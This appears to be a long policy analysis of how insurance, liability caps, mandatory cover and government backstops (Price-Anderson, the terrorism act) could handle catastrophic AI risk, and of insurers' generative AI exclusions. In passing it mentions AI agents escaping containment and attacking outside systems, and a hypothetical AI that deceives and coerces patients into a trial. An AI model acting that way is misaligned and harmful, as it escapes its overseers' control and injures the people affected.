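Contracts keep many smaller losses out of developers' premiums. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A firm that paid $60,000 in that period and lost $5 million to a faulty output could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The firm's own insurer might cover some of the rest or exclude it, but OpenAI's insurer would have no reason to charge for it.

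A defender of insurers could reply that an activity capable of causing a catastrophe should also cause smaller accidents, and that insurers would charge for those. This is plausible for an agent that keeps escaping its test environment, but less so for a model that helps one person design a pathogen, because the first claim might follow a pandemic. Even when smaller accidents do happen first, the claims may be very small. According to CSIS, none of the escapes disclosed in the summer of 2026 did substantial harm, so an insurer that looked only at the size of past claims would have seen almost no reason to worry.

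### Marsh and CSIS on broad exclusions

People in the insurance industry also doubt that a general refusal to cover AI identifies a special class of risk. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that executives of Marsh, a large insurance broker, objected to broad exclusions on an earnings call in October 2026. John Doyle, the chief executive, said the exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He pointed out that AI had produced very few claims so far and wanted to understand how the risks accumulate.

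Nick Studer, who runs the Marsh Risk division, described two kinds of AI risk. The first is a new form of a familiar danger. He thinks AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of such a loss, so excluding it would create disputes and gaps in cover. The second kind exposes flaws in existing insurance products, which insurers could fix. Studer was open to a third kind, risks unique to AI that insurers have never contemplated, but he was not certain that it exists. AI activity too dangerous to insure would presumably belong to that third kind.

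Marsh's later figures fit Studer's first category. Its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI, but said that AI "is not a peril" and amplifies other risks. Two fortnights are weak evidence of a trend. Marsh also earns money by arranging insurance, so it has a commercial reason to oppose exclusions that reduce the cover its clients can buy.

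Commercial motives could also distort warnings about AI. Some industry figures say that warnings about unpriced AI risk are overblown and help to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). It would also be a mistake to count every exclusion filed with a regulator as a judgement of danger, because the insurer may not intend to use it. AIG, for example, obtained permission to exclude AI losses but said that it had no current plans to do so.

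Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, objects to broad exclusions because they slow the adoption of AI without making it safer. Some are so wide that a mere allegation of AI use could cost a business its cover. He argues that insurers have become the main regulators of AI use in the United States by withdrawing, when they could have offered cover to customers who met safety conditions. He makes four proposals:

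1. The US standards agency NIST would run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and the law would compel reports of severe failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. State insurance commissioners would form a working group with federal agencies. It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of insurance covers AI.
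3. Congress would prepare a federal backstop, a promise to pay catastrophic losses above what insurers and the AI industry can bear, but would hold it in reserve until better loss data existed.
4. Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and speed up work on the standards for those checks. Connecticut has already passed a law for a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations from July 2027.

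These proposals would move activities from the right-hand column of the table to the left. The database would help insurers set prices with less guesswork, and the backstop would let them cover the part of a risk they can afford. Neither would directly make an AI system less dangerous. Verification might, if developers fixed faults to pass it. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose lenient verifiers, as banks and other issuers chose lenient credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that insurers relying on their work would still have money at stake. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this model of verification, funded Allen's paper.

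Allen leaves Berliner's tests of public policy and legality to courts and legislatures. He says that no insurance instrument can settle them.

### Licensing and the power to halt

Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, thinks insurance is the wrong tool for the worst harms. In an October 2026 essay in Common Dreams, he responded to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. According to press reports, the company had warned investors in its draft prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sachs wanted the sale postponed until Congress had set up a system of licensing, independent testing, liability and financial backstops.

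Sachs starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. He regards this as a privilege the state grants on the understanding that insurance, regulation or some other form of compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. When a chemical plant explodes, insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims. Such arrangements work only if money can make up for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe after it happened, so Sachs concludes that only regulation beforehand can work.

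He would require a federal licence before a frontier developer could sell shares to the public, and would apply the same rules to the frontier work of companies already listed, such as Alphabet. Independent evaluators would test models before deployment, and the state could pause training or deployment whatever the developer's contracts said. That last condition responds to Anthropic's reported commitment of at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, since a company that must pay for computers whether or not it uses them has a strong reason not to pause.

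Sachs would also require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". This is consistent with his view that compensation cannot work for the worst cases, because insurance would cover losses such as a damaged power grid, while the power to halt would be for harms that leave nobody to pay.

*Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026) takes a more favourable view of selling shares. Investors would want to know that a company can control its agents, and securities law could require independent audits of safety controls, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does for many companies' financial controls. This might well reduce the number of escaped agents, but it would do less to prevent catastrophes, because investors too can lose only what they put in. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), a polemic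 against Anthropic, reports that the share sale has since gone ahead.

Others object to licensing itself. The Daily Wire's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* argues that the senator's proposed pause would require the government to classify banned activities, measure dangerous capabilities and decide who deserves an exception. Officials would depend on the largest companies for expertise, so those companies would help write the definitions and could then afford to comply with them. The piece is partisan, but the difficulty is real. A licensing authority would need a measure of danger before it could halt anything, and rejecting insurers' refusals as that measure does not supply a better one.

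Sachs himself gives a reason to doubt that Congress is ready when he points out in *特朗普面對AI危機就如盲人引路*, a column in Chinese, that it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and never replaced it. He argues that licensing would not strangle the industry, because drug makers, airlines and nuclear power all survived it and became safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more cautious. He said in a dispute that Fortune (2026) describes that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

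### From uninsurable to forbidden

CSIS argues that, for many businesses, an activity that nobody will insure is "effectively prohibited". Allen is describing a situation he wants to change. Sachs wants to make insurance a condition of a licence. Neither argues directly that the state should forbid whatever insurers refuse, but such an argument could be built from their claims. It would start from the principle that nobody should impose a risk on others without being able to pay for the harm. If no insurer will cover an activity, the argument would continue, the developer cannot pay, so the state should forbid the activity until someone agrees to cover it.

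Sachs's licence could have this effect without an explicit ban. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. If a regulator set plausible harm at $50 billion, the boundary Trout and colleagues use, OpenAI would need about 167 times as much. Private insurers would be unlikely to sell that much, so OpenAI could get a licence only if it found the money elsewhere or the government provided the cover.

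The second step of the argument is weak because an insurer's refusal does not show that a developer cannot pay. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Insurers may also refuse because they lack data, or because a government has told them to, as with the Iranian tankers. A ban based on refusals would apply to firms that depend on a shared model for routine work, but not to ransom payments. It would also give unelected insurers power over public safety. Allen acknowledges that they have no duty to weigh public interests beyond their own losses.

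American policy on nuclear power treated danger and insurability as separate questions. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, but only under a federal licence, which dealt with whether a reactor was safe enough to run. Insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay, so in 1957 Congress created a backstop that dealt with who would pay if a reactor failed.

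A more modest rule would treat a refusal as a reason to investigate. A regulator could ask insurers whether they lacked data, feared the size of the loss, or had found something wrong with the developer's safeguards. Only the last answer would be direct evidence of danger. Even that inquiry would add little when the risk is extinction, because the case for stopping a model that could cause it would be just as strong if an insurer offered to cover it.

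## The case for a line set by the state, with mandatory or capped cover

A legislature can decide which AI events need special rules and require developers to carry cover for them, whether or not insurers would have offered it. Supporters want developers to take the cost of a catastrophe into account before it happens. They disagree about how much of that cost developers should bear and whether the law should cap their share.

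### What mandatory cover is meant to repair

A judgment-proof developer may turn down even a cheap safeguard. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains this problem in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said the harms no court could make a developer pay for include extinction, disruption so severe that the courts stop working, and losses beyond any plausible insurance policy, such as a million deaths.

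Suppose again that a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A safeguard that halved that chance would cut total expected harm by $500 million a year, but it would cut the developer's own expected loss only from $10 million to $5 million a year. The developer would therefore reject the safeguard if it cost $60 million a year.

Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $200 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly the claims it expects. The premium is $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the developer gains by spending $60 million on the safeguard. If the safeguard cost $300 million, the developer would still refuse it, unless someone also charged the developer for the other $800 billion of possible harm.

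| Who charges the developer for the risk | Yearly saving from halving the risk | Buys the safeguard at $60 million? | Buys it at $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; it can lose only its $10 billion | $5 million | No | No |
| An insurer, up to $200 billion | $100 million | Yes | No |
| An insurer up to $200 billion, and the state for the rest | $500 million | Yes | Yes |

The developer gets these savings only if the insurer notices the safeguard and cuts the premium. A flat premium would cost the developer money without giving it any reason to be careful.

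Mandatory cover also requires developers to be liable for harm, because a developer that cannot be held liable has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to its suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their own costs.

The amount of cover required determines whether a mandate works as a safety check or as a ban. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that legislators raise the required cover as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor persuade investors to put up enough capital could not deploy its model. No developer could meet a requirement of $1 trillion, while most could meet one of $100 million without anyone examining their safeguards closely.

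In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) warns against a mandate with limits of around $100 million that covers many small harms and allows many exclusions. He expects insurers under such a mandate to compete for market share and wait to learn the risk from claims. The largest companies would insure themselves through pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so no outsider would have money at stake. He would rather require a few major developers to insure only against catastrophes, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and forbid pure captives.

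### Trout's Critical AI Occurrence

A narrow mandate needs a definition of the catastrophes it covers. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed defining a "Critical AI Occurrence" as an event that causes catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. He suggests that the criteria might include a sum of money, a specific technical failure, a type of threat such as a biological weapon, or the people and objects affected, such as critical infrastructure. He does not set thresholds or say who would apply them.

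The choice of criteria could determine whether the definition covers an incident like the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which did no substantial harm. A threshold of $1 billion in losses would exclude it, but a list of technical failures that included "a model escapes containment and attacks an outside system" would cover it. If the statute contained only the general phrase, lawyers would argue over what the models could easily have done next. A list of failures would settle more cases in advance, but it would miss any failure its drafters had not imagined.

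Near misses count because of the words "easily could have caused". Suppose an agent with access to a whole state's water controls contaminates one town's supply, and 30 people fall ill. The event would qualify, so they could claim under the special rules. The developer would owe them compensation only for the injuries they suffered. A near miss that hurt nobody would produce no claims.

Liability under Trout's rules would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses. In his 2025 paper, Trout adds a reason to prefer strict liability when one insurer serves the whole industry. Courts judging negligence tend to compare a company with its industry's best practice, so a monopoly insurer could hold down claims by keeping that standard low.

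Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could hurt the people it protects if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. The objection seems strongest for ordinary accidents, where customers pay for a company's liability through its prices, and is weaker for a pandemic, since most of the victims would never have bought the product.

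Trout would also make liability exclusive, so that victims could sue the developer but not the hospital or bank that used its model. He argues that developers can usually prevent such harms most cheaply, and that this becomes more true as models act with less human direction. Exclusive liability would also spare insurers from paying for one event under several companies' policies. Trout and colleagues note that such rules typically govern only whom victims may sue, so the developer could still try to recover its money from a bank that had switched off a safeguard.

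The last element is a cap, without which Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive. He thinks raising it far beyond about $200 billion would lead developers to do less but not to be more careful. He offers the figure as an example and does not derive it.

Even with the cap, developers might be unable to get or afford cover. For catastrophic risks from frontier AI, Trout now expects insurers to refuse cover, exclude most of the important risks, or charge an annual premium of more than 10% of the policy limit. At 10%, cover of $200 billion would cost $20 billion a year, twice the assets of the developer in the table. The $200 billion is also four times the 2026 blueprint's $50 billion boundary for private cover.

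Trout gives two further reasons to make the insurance compulsory. The developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to push ahead fastest, and a premium would make it pay for the risk however low its own estimate. Compulsory insurance would also stop the safest developers from leaving the insurance pool.

### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

Trout borrowed most of this design from American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, commercial reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defences. All property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Those exclusions leave a smaller gap than today's AI exclusions do, because victims can claim under the Act.

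Private insurers provide the first layer of cover, $500 million for each site. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of the limit, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025).

Reactor owners jointly fund the second layer and pay only after an accident. If damages exceed $500 million, each owner owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so the owners could owe up to $15.0 billion in total. A surcharge of up to 5% can add $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all. Together, the two layers can provide about $16.3 billion.

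Trout and colleagues give the second layer as about $13 billion, which is roughly $2 billion too low. Their figure may predate a 2023 inflation adjustment. They also describe a third layer paid by the government, but the law provides no such automatic payment for large reactors. The U.S. Code caps an owner's liability at the total of the private layers. If damages exceed that total, Congress must review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public. Congress has not specified an amount or a source of funds, and it has kept the right to raise the money by taxing reactor owners. The Act does guarantee federal indemnity to licensees required to carry less than $560 million of cover, including those with small reactors.

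If an accident at one large reactor caused $40 billion of damage, the private money would run out well before the victims were fully compensated.

| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The site's private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
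| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $23.7 billion | $40 billion |

An international convention could add about $57 million, which hardly changes the result. The second layer would also take more than six years to collect, because the owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, or $2.3 billion in total. The regulator could ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress approved, and repay the money from the owners' later payments.

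No accident has yet gone beyond the first layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million they then had available. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident, but insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses within days, which is good evidence that the first layer works. The owners' shared payments and Congress's promise have not been tested in this way.

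The size of the cap also depends on how many incidents a court counts. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the Congressional Research Service calculates a cap of $47.8 billion, because owners would pay the second layer once for each of the three reactors. An AI statute with a cap would also have to define what counts as one incident. Depending on that definition, a developer whose faulty model harms the customers of 3,000 companies on one day might face one cap or 3,000.

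Congress also kept the insurance requirement from becoming a ban. Operators of large reactors must carry the most cover "available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" from private sources, so they never need a policy that nobody sells. An AI statute with the same wording would require little cover today, but it would avoid the effective ban that Sachs's licence could create.

An industry layer for AI would have few contributors. To match the $15 billion that 95 nuclear reactors provide, five developers would each have to promise $3 billion. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt developer could not pay, much as state guaranty associations pay the claims of failed insurers. Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another, as members of a mutual insurer do. Joint liability still could not cover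 losses larger than the industry can pay, and the same post estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

### A government indemnity with a price

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to pay for losses too large for insurers, and that developers pay a fee for each large training run. Joining the scheme would be compulsory above a set amount of "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

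He wants the fee to depend on the risk, which nuclear fees never did. The basic fee for a federal nuclear indemnity is $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity. Before any reduction the regulator allowed, the owner of a three-million-kilowatt reactor would therefore pay $90,000 a year, no matter how carefully they ran it.

For AI, a government agency would estimate the damage from each disaster, and experts would be surveyed regularly to estimate its probability. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000, a fee for the $800 billion above private cover would be $800 million. If new safeguards persuaded them that the chance had halved, the fee would fall to $400 million.

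Developers would take part in the survey, because they know most about their own models, but they would have an obvious reason to play down the danger. Trout proposes to pay respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer then earns a score:

information score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted)

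Suppose respondents predict that 25% of the experts will put the chance of disaster above 1 in 1,000, but 40% do. That answer scores log(1.6), or about 0.47, while the opposite answer scores log(0.8), or about −0.22. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. An honest answer therefore has the highest expected score if most other people answer honestly.

The payment might not outweigh a developer's interest in a lower fee, so Trout would ignore each developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee and fill most of the survey with independent experts. He would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. The method still rewards agreement that other people failed to predict, not accuracy about disasters, and experts who share a blind spot would all miss the same risk. Trout calls for more tests of how well the method works.

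The fee's design also does not fully serve its purpose. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, and his sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same for equally large runs, which is close to his complaint about nuclear fees. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards.

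The fees would help to pay for safety research, which developers underfund because their competitors benefit from it too. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

Each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give a project $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, but it also gives a single developer an incentive to pose as several.

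Money spent on research would not be available to compensate victims, so the government would have to compensate them from taxes or borrowing. Trout compares the fee to a tax on the danger. Because a developer would pay it before any harm occurred, the fee could even discourage the developer from risking extinction, a harm that insurers' expected claims leave out.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

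Weil would make developers pay for uninsurable risks through the courts. Judges and juries would add punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had run such a risk.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit patients. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 patients as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

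Under Trout's scheme, by contrast, a near miss would lead only to compensation for the harm done, here $10 million. Trout makes four objections to Weil's proposal in the paper on government indemnity. Weil's 2024 article contains answers to most of them, though it does not mention Trout by name.

| Trout's objection | Weil's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody has used punitive damages this way. It would change all of tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. | Courts usually require malice or recklessness and dislike awards far above the actual harm. State courts could change the doctrine, and so could legislators. |
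| Small accidents that reveal uninsurable risks may be hard to find. | The method works badly if such warnings are unlikely, but there is no strong reason to expect that. |
| Courts' estimates of the risk would vary widely and ignore much of what experts know. | Every policy needs such an estimate. A jury has expert witnesses and knows how the system actually failed. |
| Developers would get a vague signal, and might spend more on lawyers than on safety. | Legislators could set the rules in advance and require insurance, so that developers pay premiums from the day they deploy. |

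Weil has the stronger argument in the third exchange. Trout relies on a survey, and Weil on a jury, to quantify the risk of an event that has never happened, but the jury has at least seen the system fail. However, the jury sees that failure after deployment, perhaps years later, while a fee is due before the training run.

The second objection is more serious. In the clinical example, the award matches the risk only if an accident is certain to reveal the risk. If there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out, a developer facing a $2 billion award expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. The court could raise the award to $20 billion to compensate, but a developer with $10 billion in assets could not pay it. The rarer the warnings, the more likely the required award is to exceed the developer's assets, which is the judgment-proof problem Weil's remedy was meant to solve.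 In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that give no warning.

Compulsory insurance would help a developer pay large awards, but several states, including California and New York, bar insurers from covering punitive damages. Weil's legislation would also have to change that rule, or insurers could not legally cover those awards even where they could afford to.

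### The terrorism backstop

American insurers already rely on a public official to decide whether an attack counts as terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer businesses terrorism cover. The Treasury pays part of their claims after a large attack, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. The act must be violent or dangerous, do its damage in the United States (with a few exceptions), and be part of an effort to coerce civilians or influence the government. The Treasury Secretary cannot certify an attack that causes insured losses of $5 million or less.

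After certification, the Treasury pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer then bears claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines concerned, and the Treasury pays 80% of the rest, until losses across the industry reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in claims would bear $200 million plus a fifth of the remaining $500 million, and the Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

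Under this definition, the Secretary could certify an attack in which terrorists used an AI model against a power grid, but not a grid failure that the model caused without anyone intending it, because nobody would have been trying to coerce anyone. A backstop for AI would need a trigger that did not depend on human motive, and Trout's list of technical failures is one candidate.

An official with the power to certify an event may decline to do so. The US Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 as an act of terrorism, though most people would call it one. Insurers might face the same uncertainty over an AI failure if the government had political or budgetary reasons not to certify it.

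Insurers pay the government nothing in advance for this protection. Trout and colleagues call it a "straight subsidy" and cite a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that it has created moral hazard. The Treasury can later recover some of its payments through a surcharge on policyholders, which reduces the cost to taxpayers. But the surcharge would do little to make a careless insurer more careful, since customers of other insurers would pay it too.

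Congress meant the programme to last three years but has extended it several times. The 2019 extension runs to the end of 2027. Trout wants any AI scheme to have an expiry date too, so that private companies take on more of the risk as they learn to manage it. By contrast, Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act's authority to indemnify new reactors until the end of 2065, more than a century after the Act began as an aid to a new industry.

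### The American debate in autumn 2026

The Trump administration supports liability but has not proposed mandatory insurance to cover it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

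Existing law may be too unsettled to rely on that heavily. Eastland reports that few precedents settle who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent, or how careful a developer has to be. Developers and their customers both shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other. Trout's exclusive liability would settle who pays, but it would take new legislation, which the administration is trying to avoid.

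*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that some people in the AI industry have called for a federal liability backstop. Specialist insurers told the Journal that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said those developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business gains if people worry about the shortage, but Munich Re's $50 million limit for errors by AI models is consistent with his claim.

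Developers that signed September's voluntary White House accord are supposed to report safety problems internally. Sacks, now a member of the new task force, has said an insurer could sometimes use such a report to deny executives cover for personal liability. That threat might make executives fix problems faster, but it might also lead them to keep problems out of written reports, so insurers and regulators would know less.

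Under liability alone, the developer in the first table would still have a reason to reject the $60 million safeguard, because it can lose at most $10 billion. A free backstop could strengthen that reason if it also protected the developer's own assets. Weil called for compulsory liability insurance in AI Frontiers in July. Neither the administration's position nor the industry's request, as reported, includes it.

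### Does a cap subsidise the danger?

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that its cap subsidises nuclear power, because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that victims get a dependable source of money, probably sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, because a scheme that compensates victims reliably can still weaken owners' incentive to be careful.

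Trout defends a cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If a developer has $10 billion, a cap of $200 billion with compulsory insurance makes it responsible for 20 times as much as before. That argument works only while the cap is well above the developer's wealth. The same cap would relieve a developer with $500 billion in assets of up to $300 billion in liability. Legislators would have to keep raising the cap as developers grew, or tie it to developers' assets.

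Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, he argues, so they can reasonably limit its owner's liability. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout claims that a higher cap would only reduce activity. Weil replies that less activity is the right result when a training run is worth less than the harm it might cause. Trout also points out that AI may bring large benefits that developers cannot charge for, and that high premiums could discourage them. Weil would fund those benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, without reducing what developers pay for the risk they create.

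The subsidy depends on how much the government charges for the risk above the cap. In the example with $1 trillion of possible harm, a $200 billion cap removes $800 million a year of expected cost from the developer. If the government charges nothing, the subsidy is the full $800 million. If it charges $800 million a year through Trout's indemnity, the subsidy disappears, and the developer has a reason to buy even the $300 million safeguard. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income, but this is weak evidence that its fees were high enough, because a scheme that insures against rare disasters makes money every year until one happens.

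Setting the correct fee requires the correct probability, and a small disagreement among experts about how likely a rare event is can change the fee enormously. At 1 in 10,000, the fee for the $800 billion above the cap would be $80 million, and at 1 in 100 it would be $8 billion. A large developer could easily pay $80 million, but an $8 billion fee might make it abandon the training run.

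## Whether policy wording can separate dangerous AI activity from the rest

An insurer or legislature that decides some AI activity is too dangerous to insure must define that activity in words a court can apply to a particular loss. American insurers already have such wording in the generative AI exclusions that Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) published in July 2025 for use from January 2026. ISO forms underlie roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, so ISO's definitions could easily become the market standard.

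### What the exclusions remove

A commercial general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays when the policyholder injures someone or damages their property. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some breaches of privacy and copyright. Verisk's forms are optional additions to these policies. The Big I, an association of American insurance agents, describes the main ones in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

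| Form | Policy it changes | Harm from generative AI that it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | A chatbot calls a customer a thief |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (harm after a sale or a finished job) | Bodily injury and property damage | A builder's AI-generated design leads to a collapse |

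All of them define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Verisk based this definition on those of government bodies and the association of state insurance regulators. It doesn't refer to the harm a system could cause, so the way it groups AI activities has little to do with how dangerous they are.

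| Activity | Danger to the public | Generative AI under the ISO definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A bakery uses a chatbot to write adverts | Slight | Yes |
| A laboratory uses a model to design a pathogen | Extreme | Yes |
| A predictive model opens and closes valves at a chemical plant | Possibly severe | Unclear; a court would have to decide whether a control signal is a "response" |

An insurer that attaches only CG 40 48 excludes defamation but still covers bodily injury, which is the more dangerous harm. It might have a good commercial reason for this, since AI systems produce a lot of text that leads to many lawsuits.

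The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader, "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. According to Big I, it applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", not just the policyholder. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion extends to a failure to recognise AI content that someone else made. If a fraudster cloned a chief executive's voice to obtain a payment and shareholders sued the directors for approving it, the insurer could refuse the claim even if the company used no AI.

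Berkley's exclusion also removes cover for claims about the policyholder's own AI procedures, so a board that adopted strict safety rules would lose the same cover as one that adopted none.

Insurers can reasonably defend a blunt definition. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped to write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. With an exclusion, a bakery that loses cover for its chatbot is still covered if a customer slips on the floor. A court can also usually establish whether someone used generative AI more easily than whether the use was dangerous. But these arguments would support any boundary that was easy to apply. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that AIG, explaining its own exclusions to the Illinois regulator, called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and expected claims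 to become more likely over time. Wide use is a reason to expect many claims, but most of them could be small.

### How many insurers use them

Two figures cited as evidence that the exclusions have spread are weaker than they look. Hunton, a law firm that represents policyholders, reports in *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes's article *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* uses the same number with a different meaning and attributes it to Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance.

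Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July, from 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were already in force. It counted umbrella, package and professional liability policies as well as general liability. If both articles rely on the same review, as seems likely from the numbers, Hunton's understates the number of filings and misdescribes the policies they concern.

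Neither total counts the customers who have lost cover. An insurer that files one form in 30 states presumably creates 30 records, and it may attach the form to every policy or to none. The total also leaves out most of the market in which insurers sell policies without filing their forms with a state. Some exclusions have certainly reached customers. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, warns of gaps that brokers have not yet spotted. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies. But Lam, whose company sells the forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

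Trout and colleagues' other figure, that American regulators have approved over 80% of the forms, comes from an April 2026 article in The Information, a technology news site. PYMNTS, citing the same article, describes the figure as the share of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers that regulators approved. If PYMNTS is right, the figure covers only those three large insurers, and the blueprint applies it too widely.

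Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports a much lower approval rate from a broader count. Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurers' filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% of filings and disapproved less than 1% in data up to 21 April. Most of the rest were probably still waiting for a decision. If so, regulators approved about 98% of the filings they had decided, and the two sources agree that regulators rarely object.

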